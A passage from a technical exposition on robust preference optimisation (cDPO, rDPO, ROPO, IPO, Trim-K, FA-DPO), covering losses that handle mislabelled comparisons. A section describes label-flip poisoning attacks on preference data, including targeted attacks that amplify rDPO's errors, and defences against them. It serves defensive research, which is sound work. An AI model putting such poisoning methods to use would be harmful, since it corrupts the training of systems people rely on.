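Huang and colleagues assume that labels are random draws from the preference the model should learn, so their ε accounts for chance variation, not flipped labels. Their result also assumes an update from a single label. Averaging over 16 labels on equivalent comparisons removes most of the variation, and minimising the same squared error then gives an ε of about 0.017 instead of 0.18 when q is 0.9. They acknowledge that their analysis is difficult to extend to larger batches.

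In practice nobody knows q for each pair, so the paper's method, confidence-aware label smoothing, relies on the model's own predictions instead. It groups comparisons by how confident the model is and sets ε for each group to the fraction of labels that have contradicted the model's prediction. This takes almost no extra computation. In theory, unanimous labels now lead to a prediction of 1, which fixes the problem with refusals. On the running example the method settles at 0.615, even lower than the 0.644 of constant smoothing. And if the model has confidently learned a misconception that most annotators share, few labels contradict it, so the method treats those labels as more reliable.

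Huang and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. GPT-4 and a reward model both rated its responses higher than DPO's more often than the reverse, including when the DPO baseline used constant smoothing. No human judges took part. Later work, such as *RE-PO*, estimates the reliability of each label separately rather than assuming that all labels are equally reliable.

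Constant smoothing remains easy to use, but it is off by default. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, described cDPO as a small change to DPO, controlled by a label-smoothing setting from 0 (the default) to 0.5. The current page, *DPO Trainer*, keeps the setting and its default but documents it only for robust DPO and one other method. In robust DPO, raising the setting increases each label's effect on training.

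## Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Randomly flipped labels pull a model's predictions toward one half, and smoothing pulls them further. A developer who knows the flip rate can try to undo this pull, either by adding the assumed error to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label or by changing the loss so that the error cancels on average. With unlimited data both methods lead to the same model, but they behave very differently once a model starts to memorise its labels.

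### Forward correction

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built their assumed 10% of random answers into the model's prediction, by replacing σ(d) in the loss with

0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05,

which keeps the predicted chance of any recorded choice between 0.05 and 0.95. For a general flip rate, this gives the exact loss that cDPO only bounds from above, minus the logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d). Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, called the method *forward correction*.

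In the running example, 74% of the recorded labels favour A and ε is 0.2. A model that pools many similar comparisons still predicts the share of labels it sees, but that prediction is now 0.2 + 0.6σ(d). Setting this equal to 0.74 gives σ(d) = 0.9 and a margin d of 2.2, the same as with clean labels. After training, the developer drops the error term and uses the scores as they are.

Forward correction also limits how much a single label can matter. The label's predicted probability never falls below ε, so its loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 1.61 at ε = 0.2 and 3.0 under the 2017 assumption. The ordinary loss has no upper limit. Near its limit, the corrected loss is almost flat, so the label has very little effect on training. At ε = 0.2, if the model gives the better response a probability of 0.9, a mistaken label pushes the margin down with a gradient of 0.21, compared with 0.9 under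 the ordinary loss. At a probability of 0.993, the corrected gradient is only 0.02.

This helps as long as the model is confident for good reasons. If it has become confident in the wrong response, correct labels lose influence in the same way. DPO begins with every margin at zero, so the model has no confident mistakes at the start, but an early mistake could be hard to reverse.

The ceiling doesn't prevent memorising. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, consider a case with two classes, one clearly correct answer per example, and 40% of the labels flipped. A model that knew every correct answer, but had never seen the labels, would have an average loss of 0.673. A model that memorises the labels can reach 0.511 under forward correction, and zero under the ordinary loss. Training with forward correction can therefore still lower the loss by fitting mistakes, although by less than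 under the ordinary loss. They propose setting a floor at an estimate of the 0.673, and reversing the direction of training whenever the average loss on a batch drops below it.

### Backward correction and robust DPO

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues changed the loss rather than the prediction. They looked for a loss whose average on flipped labels would equal the ordinary loss on clean ones.

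Let L(A) and L(B) be the ordinary losses for a label favouring A or B, and let C(A) and C(B) be the corrected losses. If the correct label is A, the developer sees A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. The average corrected loss should equal L(A), so

(1 − ε)C(A) + εC(B) = L(A).

The same reasoning for a correct label of B gives

(1 − ε)C(B) + εC(A) = L(B).

Solving the pair of equations gives

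C(A) = [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss for a recorded label is thus the ordinary loss, scaled up, minus a share of the loss for the opposite label. Patrini and colleagues extended the formula to many classes under the name *backward correction*. In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, including Natarajan, applied it to DPO as robust DPO (rDPO). They note that the formula also works for reward models and several other preference losses.

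With ε at 0.2, the weights are 4/3 on the recorded label and −1/3 on the opposite one. A label for A then acts as a target of 1.33 for A, and a label for B as a target of −0.33. No prediction can reach either number, but it can reach their average:

0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.9.

This is the clean preference probability again, so under DPO the language model moves as far as clean labels would have taken it.

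The 2013 formula also allows a different flip rate for each class. For preferences a single rate usually makes sense, because it is arbitrary which response is called A. But a developer could always call the longer response A. Suppose annotators choose the longer response by mistake 30% of the time when the shorter one is better, and make the opposite mistake 10% of the time. The clean probability is then (q − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3 − 0.1), so if 60% of labels favour the longer response, the clean probability is 50%. rDPO can't make this correction because it uses one rate for errors in both directions.

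### Smoothing with a negative rate

cDPO and rDPO start from the same assumption about annotators and adjust the labels in opposite directions. At ε = 0.2, cDPO lowers the target for the chosen response from 1 to 0.8, while rDPO raises it to 1.33. In the smoothing formula, rDPO amounts to a smoothing rate of −ε/(1 − 2ε), or −0.33.

Wei and colleagues give a rule that covers both. Let r be the smoothing rate in the image literature's convention, which is twice the ε of cDPO. Smoothing multiplies every target's distance from one half by 1 − r, and random flips at a rate e multiply it by 1 − 2e. Suppose a rate of r* would work best on clean labels. To end up with the same total shrinkage on flipped labels, the developer needs

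(1 − r)(1 − 2e) = 1 − r*, which gives r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e).

If clean labels would need no smoothing and 20% of the labels are flipped, the formula gives r = −0.67. Halving this to match the preference convention gives −0.33, the rate rDPO uses. If clean labels would need r* = 0.4, which is cDPO at ε = 0.2, the formula gives r = 0 because the flips already provide all the smoothing needed, so plain DPO would be the right choice.

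So a developer needs to know both the flip rate and how much smoothing would help even without errors, but cDPO and rDPO each take only one number. Wei and colleagues recommend starting with the ordinary loss and switching to a negative smoothing rate later, since networks tend to learn the clean and easy examples first.

The shared starting point of cDPO and rDPO has led to some confusion over their names. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints the cDPO formula, with a plus sign between the two losses and no denominator, under the name rDPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints the correct rDPO formula. The label-smoothing setting in Hugging Face's library adds to the confusion because it does the reverse of smoothing for rDPO. A reader can tell which loss a paper used by checking its behavior at very large margins,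 where the cDPO loss rises and the rDPO loss falls below zero.

### The cost in data

Correcting the loss removes the bias caused by flipped labels, but it cannot recover the information lost to them. Estimating p from q requires dividing by 1 − 2ε, which also magnifies any sampling error in q.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues turn this into a bound. For n comparisons and k trained parameters, the error in what rDPO learns is at most of the order of

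[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(k/n).

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so matching the accuracy of DPO on clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, where ε is the flip rate. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. This simple bound applies to models in which only the last layer is trained, and it requires the reference model's responses to be varied enough to cover what the new model might write. For a full neural network, the paper's bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as the data grow.

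These factors come from comparing upper limits on the error, and a particular comparison can need more labels than they suggest. In the running example, estimating p from 100 clean labels gives a standard error of 0.03. With 20% of the labels flipped, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.073, so it takes about six times as many labels to match the accuracy of clean ones. The factor of 2.8 is exact only when people are evenly split.

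Training without a correction also needs more data when labels are flipped. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO and two related losses, all uncorrected. On data where good and bad responses are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed to keep errors low grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. The need for extra data therefore comes mainly from the flips, whether or not the developer corrects the loss.

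### When the model memorises

The corrected loss has a simpler form that makes its main weakness visible. The loss for the reversed label equals the ordinary loss plus the margin d, so the rDPO loss is

−log σ(d) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · d.

The corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus a bonus for every unit of margin in favor of the labeled choice. Over many similar comparisons, the bonuses partly cancel because 74% of the labels favor A and 26% favor B. The remaining bonus is just enough to raise the prediction from 0.74 to 0.9. If the model fits each pair separately, the bonuses don't cancel and the loss has no lower limit. For a margin d and error rate ε, the upward push on the margin is then 1 − σ(d) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε).

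The table compares the push from one label at ε = 0.2.

| Margin for the chosen response (d) | Plain DPO | cDPO | Forward correction | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 1.33 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.19 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.20 | 0.00003 | 0.33 |

Plain DPO and forward correction also have no finite target for a single label, but their gradients shrink so quickly that the margin soon grows very slowly. Under rDPO, the margin keeps growing at a steady rate for as long as training lasts, even when the label is mistaken. With 100 separate pairs and one label each, rDPO pushes the model toward B without limit on the 26 pairs whose label favours B, and faster than plain DPO would.

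Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO updates are "more aggressive in the wrong direction" when a label is flipped. They reply that most labels are not flipped, so the average update still moves the model in the right direction. This holds when different comparisons teach the model the same things. When the model already gives the better response a probability of 0.9, a mistaken label has as much effect as nine correct ones under plain DPO, but only about three under rDPO (update weights of 1.23 and 0.43). However, averaging does not help with a pair that the model has memorized.

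A lower learning rate does not solve the problem, because it scales every label's push on the model equally. At ε = 0.4, a label that the model already predicts with near certainty still pushes two-thirds as hard as one to which the model assigns almost no probability.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) traces the problem to the proof that the corrected loss is right on average. The proof treats the model's prediction as fixed while the label varies at random. Once a model has memorised the label, its prediction depends on whether that label was flipped, so the proof no longer applies. Liu calls this the "memorization paradox".

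### Smoothing or correction

Liu also worked out which method does better when a model memorises its targets, which depends on how many labels each example has. Correction gives a lower error than smoothing when most of an example's labels are right, and a higher error when most are wrong.

For example, suppose three people label a comparison, two choose A, and ε is 0.2. Correction changes A's share from 0.67 to 0.78, and smoothing changes it to 0.60. If A is correct, the probability left on the wrong response is 0.22 with correction and 0.40 with smoothing. If B is correct, that probability is 0.78 with correction and 0.60 with smoothing. With three labels, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. With seven, this falls to about 3%, which makes correction fairly safe.

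Most preference data have only one label per comparison, but Liu notes that several labels on one example can stand for several similar examples with one label each. In this sense, common kinds of prompt have many labels and rare kinds have few, so correction is most likely to amplify mistakes on unusual prompts.

With a single label, correction fully memorises the label, while smoothing leaves some doubt. Liu measures how often an answer drawn at random from the model's predictions would be wrong. By that measure, correction does better on average, with an error of 20% at ε = 0.2 against 32% for smoothing. Smoothing looks much better if confident mistakes are penalised more heavily. If both responses were equally likely to be correct before labelling, a single label for A is right 80% of the time, so the most accurate prediction is 0.8, which is what cDPO produces.

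The same flip rate can therefore justify either method. A model that memorises should hold its prediction at 0.8 because it has only one unreliable label for each comparison, whereas a model that pools many comparisons should move from 0.74 to 0.9 because the pooled share understates the true preference. Large language models probably pool what is common and memorise what is rare, and they shift toward memorising with every further pass through the data.

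### When the assumed rate is wrong

In practice, developers have to guess the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. If developers assume a rate of ε and the model pools its data, the model learns (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), whether or not ε is right. In the running example, the true rate is 0.2.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference for A |
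|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | no finite margin (the target is 1.10) |

Guessing too low an error rate leaves part of the bias in place, but is still better than no correction. Guessing too high makes the model overconfident, and past a certain point the target exceeds 1, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. The margin then keeps growing under both forward correction and rDPO, but the gradient driving it fades only under forward correction.

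When the share of labels for one response exceeds 1 − ε, the corrected target is above 1, which is not a valid probability. If a developer accepted one of the higher published noise estimates and set ε to 0.3, the target would exceed 1 for every kind of comparison where more than 70% of annotators agree. The correction also treats the minority's labels as errors when people disagree because their tastes differ. If 74% of annotators prefer A and nobody has erred, rDPO at ε = 0.2 still trains the model toward a 0.9 probability that A is preferred.

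An error rate that is correct on average can also be wrong for almost every comparison, as in the earlier dataset, where half the comparisons are error-free refusals and half are factual questions with 40% errors. At ε = 0.2, the undisputed refusals get a target of 1.33, and their margins grow without limit. The target for the true answers rises only from 0.60 to 0.67, although it should be close to 1. rDPO therefore makes its largest correction to the refusals, which needed none. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises both methods for applying the same correction to every comparison.

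A constant correction also cannot overturn a wrong majority. If only 34% of labels favor the better response because of a shared misconception, rDPO lowers the predicted probability that this response is better to 0.23, which is further from the truth.

### How the corrections have performed

Patrini and colleagues compared forward and backward correction on images and text, giving each the true error rates. With 20% random errors on CIFAR-10, a network without correction classified 83.7% of test images correctly. Forward correction raised this to 85.6% and backward correction lowered it to 81.5%. When they flipped 60% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, such as trucks to cars, accuracy was 57.6% without correction, 84.5% with forward correction and 75.2% with backward correction.

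In theory, forward and backward correction should perform equally well given enough data. Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction is harder to optimise because it combines losses with weights of very different sizes. The gap was much smaller with two classes, the case that resembles preferences. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, with error rates of 5% in one direction and 40% in the other, accuracy was 58.1% without correction, 80.9% with forward correction and 82.1% with backward. Estimating the error rates from the noisy labels lowered accuracy to 73.0% with forward correction and 77.0% with backward.

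Im and Li tested how flipped labels affect language models under plain training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that someone with a given trait would or would not make, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. For one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties who cannot communicate), the model's internal representations separated the two kinds of statement widely, and accuracy on clean test data held up well until the flip rate was high. Statements about another trait, a desire to remove safety precautions, were less well separated, and accuracy began to fall toward chance much sooner. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more clearly and was more robust, while a smaller model was less robust.

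With plentiful data, a constant correction would not change these accuracies, since it alters the margins and leaves the ranking alone.

The main rDPO experiment shows how much the margins can matter. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small 2019 model, to continue film reviews positively from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct preferences. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The classifier then scored the model's new reviews, with 1 as the best possible score.

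| Training method | Mean score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

The margins explain this order quite well. The classifier always prefers the same response in a pair, so p is 1. With 40% flips, plain DPO has a target probability of 0.6, which at β = 0.1 raises the odds of the better response by a factor of about 58. cDPO with ε at 0.4 has a target of 0.52, which raises the odds by a factor of about two. rDPO sets no upper limit on this factor. The errors were also truly random, every pair had a clear answer, and training made fewer than two passes over the data, which left little opportunity to memorise. These conditions suited rDPO, so the experiment confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold.

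Smoothing did better in a second version of the test, which trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Scores were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction. Reward models with smoothed labels may therefore behave differently from cDPO.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF, whose true error rate nobody knows. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, and 0.1 worked best. They then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, with other language models as judges. For Llama-2-7B the improvement was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. For GPT-2 Large it was 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%.

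These results are weaker evidence that rDPO corrects human error. The researchers tuned ε for rDPO and reused that value for cDPO. rDPO also makes a larger update for every label, right or wrong, so some of its advantage may come from moving further from the reference model, and a lower β might have done the same for plain DPO. Later tests have been less favourable, even with artificial flips. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), rDPO was given the true flip rate and still recovered only part of the performance lost to the flips.

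## Losses built for unknown or hostile errors

rDPO needs a flip rate, which developers usually have to guess. Other losses need no rate. Some tolerate random flips at any rate below one half. Others limit how far a single label can move the model, which also matters if somebody flips labels on purpose.

### The symmetry condition

Let ℓ(d) be the loss for a correct label when the model's margin for the chosen response is d. If annotators flip labels at a constant rate ε, the average loss becomes

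(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d).

Now suppose that the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same number, so that ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) = C. Replacing ℓ(−d) with C − ℓ(d) gives

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εC.

If ε is below one half, this is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. The same model therefore minimises both, and the developer does not need to know ε.

The logistic loss in DPO fails this condition because its values for the two possible labels add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 5.01 at a margin of 5. The loss σ(−d), where d is the margin, is the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator did not choose. It meets the condition because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1 for every d.

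The loss σ(−d) tolerates flipped labels, but it also erases the difference between a unanimous verdict and a 60–40 split in taste. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best model under this loss gives a probability of 1 to whichever response most labels favour. In the running example, 74% of the recorded labels favour A and 90% of the clean ones would, but the model learns a probability of 1 in both cases. Flips do no harm because they change only the size of the majority, which has no effect on the best model.

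This helps in the earlier dataset of undisputed refusals and hard factual questions. A constant correction left the model's probability for the true answers at 0.67, but σ(−d) takes it to 1, as it does for the refusals, because 60% of the labels favour the true answers and a majority is enough. With the popular misconception, only 34% of labels favour the better response, so σ(−d) takes the probability for the worse one to 1.

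### Reducing the pull of contradicted labels

ROPO (robust preference optimization) mixes the two losses:

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(d) + ασ(−d)].

Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments, so σ(−d) dominates the mixture. They keep some of the DPO loss because its softer predictions may protect minority views. The mixture is only approximately noise-tolerant. On the running example, it settles at 0.97, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

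The full method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and retrains. For each discarded pair's prompt, the model writes new responses, and the method adds a pair that ranks one of the original responses above a new one.

Liang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in three datasets and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with reference responses. On Reddit summaries, flipping 40% of the labels lowered Mistral-7B's win rate from 63.0% to 49.6% under DPO, but only from 79.0% to 75.8% under their method, ROPO. They take ROPO's 16-point lead without added flips as a sign that the dataset already contained many errors, though the lead could also come from ROPO's extra training pairs. A test on a chat dataset better separates the effects of ROPO's components. With 40% flips, DPO scored 82.7%, ROPO's loss alone 86.3%, and the loss with filtering 88.1%. Without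 added flips, the loss alone scored 89.2%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%.

Dr. DPO, a 2024 method whose name refers to distributional robustness, averages the losses differently. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for each label, it minimises

−β′ log(average of e^(−ℓ/β′)),

where β′ is a setting separate from DPO's β. Distributional robustness normally means preparing for the worst mixture of examples, which would give high-loss labels more weight. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out that this formula does the opposite. Each label's weight is proportional to e^(−ℓ/β′), so labels that contradict the model count for less. When β′ is 1, this weight is simply σ(d), and minimising the loss over a whole dataset gives the same model as minimising the average of σ(−d). Dr. DPO then has the same tolerance to random flips, and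 the same indifference to the size of a majority.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) gets to a similar place from statistics. Ordinary DPO fits the labels by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is very sensitive to outliers. Hölder-DPO replaces it with the Hölder divergence, a broader family that includes more robust measures. Leaving out a normalising term, the part of such a loss that depends on the labels behaves like

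[1 − σ(d)^γ] / γ,

with γ above zero. A value of γ close to zero gives nearly the DPO loss, and γ = 1 gives σ(−d). Each label pushes on the margin with a force of σ(d)^γ · σ(−d), which fades to nothing as the contradiction becomes extreme. Statisticians call such an estimator *redescending*. The method assumes that the model is mostly right by the time it contradicts a label strongly.

### A finite target

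IPO (identity preference optimization), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for DPO's infinite margins, uses a squared loss. With the same penalty strength β as DPO, it is

(d − ½)² / β².

Every label has a target margin of one half. At β = 0.1, reaching that margin raises the odds of the chosen response by a factor of about 148. A mistaken label that the model memorises raises the odds by no more than this.

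IPO fails the symmetry condition. If a share q of similar labels favours A, the margin settles at q − ½, which is 0.24 in the running example instead of the 0.40 that clean labels would give. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to handle preferences that look unanimous in a small sample, not to model flipped labels. In one of their examples with four responses, DPO picks a response that wins 99% of the time against one rival but 25% against each of the other two. IPO picks the one that beats each of its three rivals 75% of the time.

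The table compares how hard a single label pushes on the margin. The values should be compared within each column, because a change in the learning rate can rescale a whole column.

| Margin for the chosen response (d) | Plain DPO | σ(−d) alone | ROPO (α = 14) | IPO (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 5.5 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
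| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | −4.5 |

IPO limits the margin that a label pushes the model toward, but the push gets stronger the more the model disagrees with the label. Its squared loss can also narrow the gap between two responses when another label supports their ranking. If annotators prefer C to B and B to A, IPO places C two target margins above A. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that adding a label for C over A, which should increase confidence in the ranking, shrinks that gap to one and a third target margins.

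### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Conservative DPO lowers the target for every label. In reinforcement learning, "conservative" more often means choosing a policy that would still do reasonably well if the reward were the worst one consistent with the data. This pessimism applies to the reward inferred from all the labels together and doesn't change the individual labels.

Fisch and colleagues begin by putting the separate reward model back. They train it on the preference labels, then train the language model so that its margins match the differences in reward:

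[r(A) − r(B) − d]².

They call this *distillation*. Rewards are finite, so the margins are too. The reward model can also be larger than the language model.

To allow for a wrong reward model, they use a set S of plausible ones and look for the language model π that does best in the worst case:

maximise over π, minimum over r in S, of [average r under π − average r under π_ref] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

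The bracket is the improvement over the reference model, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from it. Fisch and colleagues reduce this to a simpler problem. Each reward model in S has its own best language model, and the pessimistic choice is the one closest to the reference model. In practice, they match the margins to whichever reward model in S fits best on each batch and add a second penalty for drifting from the reference model.

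If S is too small, it may not contain a good reward. If it is too large, almost any change to the language model will be penalised by at least one reward in S, so training will hardly change the model.

Their main experiment tested a bias towards length in summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained on human preferences relabelled all the pairs and later scored the results, so every label was correct by the test's own standard. The researchers then selected 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the pessimistic version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

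When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with pessimism but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time.

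These results show that pessimism can help with a bias the developer has already thought of. The five reward models differed in exactly the respect the experiment manipulated. When Fisch and colleagues instead built the set from checkpoints of a single training run, they saw no gain. An unsuspected bias would probably be present in every reward model in the set, and taking the worst case over S would then not protect against it.

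### Flips chosen by an attacker

Random label flips partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose flips that all push in the same direction. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can flip up to K of N labels and a developer who knows only an upper limit on K.

Their defence relies on a property of *log-linear* models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features and train only the weights. Under DPO, the upward push from a label for A and the downward push from a label for B add up to 1, whatever the model currently predicts. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient by βv, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. The developer can compute the length of βv, the pair's impact score, before training. An attacker can't disguise this score, because it is the same whichever response the label favours.

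Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight,

e^(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ),

where rank 1 is the highest score and τ controls how gently the weights fall. Neither method tries to work out which labels the attacker flipped.

If δ is the highest score left after trimming, then for any choice of up to K flips, the gradient differs from that of clean DPO on the full data by at most

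(the change that trimming itself causes) + Kδ/(N − K).

Under further assumptions, this also limits how far the trained model can end up from the clean one, however long training lasts. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker flips more than K labels. The limit on gradient error that a developer can compute from the scores for Trim-K is also never smaller than the limit with no defence, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. Trim-K has a real advantage only if the removed pairs pull the model in much the same direction as the remaining ones.

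Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained by DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. One attack flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest impact scores. Another, a targeted attack, chose flips that would move the model in the direction opposite to clean training. Some versions of the methods add a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference model. KLDPO, an existing method, gives high-loss labels more weight.

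| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

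rDPO is by far the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, where its correction amplifies the attacker's labels. Dr. DPO does almost as badly. Once the model has begun to fit the false labels, the clean labels that oppose them have a high loss and so lose weight.

Trim-K's best result was nearly guaranteed, because the attack in that test flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, and trimming alone did worse than plain DPO. The penalty provided most of the protection against that attack, and adding trimming helped a little.

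A 30% attack is also extreme, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. With 5% targeted flips, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than plain DPO on all three datasets. Their guarantee does not cover full language models, in which a flip's effect changes during training. In a small neural network under a 30% attack, trimming helped only when combined with the penalty, as before.

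### When the unusual label is right

ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO give less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. This is reasonable if the model has learned the truth from the other labels, but a contradiction can also mean that one annotator noticed something the others missed.

Suppose ten annotators compare similar pairs of answers about cleaning a bathroom. Nine prefer the more detailed answer, which recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. The tenth knows that this produces chlorine gas and picks the other answer. Under plain DPO, the predicted preference for the dangerous answer converges to 0.9, because the tenth label has a larger gradient there than each of the others. Under the loss σ(−d), all ten labels have gradients of equal size at any margin d, so the nine always outweigh the one and the prediction goes to 1. Both results would be the same if the nine were right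 and the tenth had clicked the wrong button.

A better model would not fully solve this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that even a developer who knows the true margin d cannot always tell whether a single label has been flipped. If the label is equally likely to be flipped or not, any rule for deciding which will be wrong with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), or 10% at a margin of 2.2. In the bleach example the learned margin has the wrong sign, so a more confident model would be more likely to reject the one correct label.

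Trim-K avoids this mistake because its scores don't depend on the model's predictions. But it removes the pairs whose responses differ most, and these may be the most informative, such as a refusal next to a full set of harmful instructions. Yang and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of pairs at random, using the penalty in both cases. In their tests on clean data, Trim-K moved the model further from the clean one than random removal did.

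ROPO's filter also discards correct labels. In one test, about 40% of the pairs it would drop had labels that the researchers had not flipped. Liang and colleagues generate replacement pairs partly because filtering can lose important prompts. A replacement keeps the prompt but omits the annotator's choice between the two original answers. Either original can enter the new pair as the preferred response, and the method selects the pair with the lowest loss. In the bleach example, the preferred response could well be the dangerous answer.

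## Estimating which comparisons are mislabelled

The robust losses reduce the influence of suspicious labels without estimating how likely each one is to be wrong. Several newer methods attempt that estimate. They give each comparison i its own flip rate, so the noise equation becomes

q_i = (1 − ε_i)p_i + ε_i(1 − p_i).

This would suit the earlier dataset of undisputed refusals and hard factual questions. With an error rate of 0 for the refusals and 0.4 for the questions, the observed share of 0.6 for the true answers becomes (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 1, and the share for the refusals doesn't change. But each comparison then has two unknowns and usually only one label. The rest of the information has to come from properties of the text that make mistakes likely, or from the model's own prediction of which response is better.

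### Predicting errors from the text

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method that *When Human Preferences Flip* introduces, assumes that visible properties of a comparison determine how often people get it wrong. A logistic regression predicts the flip rate from three pairs of numbers:

- the average length of the two responses, and the difference in length
- their average log-probability under the language model (a measure of perplexity, or how surprising the text is), and the difference
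- their average DPO score, and the size of the margin between them

The reasoning is that long or convoluted responses tire annotators, and that annotators make more mistakes on close calls. All six numbers are the same whichever response the annotator chose, so the regression can identify which kinds of comparison are error-prone but not which of their labels are wrong.

The predicted rate then goes into the forward-corrected loss, −log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)], with a separate ε for each pair. The push on the margin is

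(1 − 2ε)σ(d)σ(−d) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)].

| Flip rate for this label (ε) | Push if the model gives the chosen response 0.1 | Push at 0.5 | Push at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 |

A label with a 0.5 chance of being wrong gives no information about which response is better, and one with a higher chance is evidence for the other response. A constant correction can't selectively ignore or reverse individual labels in this way.

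The regression still cannot distinguish mislabelling from real disagreement. If 60% of the labels on a group of long answers favour the truly preferred answer, the data fit equally well whether everyone agrees and 40% of the labels are flipped, or no labels are flipped and people really split 60–40. The proof that the flip model converges assumes that the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. In practice, training relies on the fact that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise mistakes, so it first fits the flip model to the language model's early predictions, then updates the two in turn. On HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred responses, this warm-up raised the win rate from 53.2% to 82.9% under one schedule and from 76.9% to 82.9% under another.

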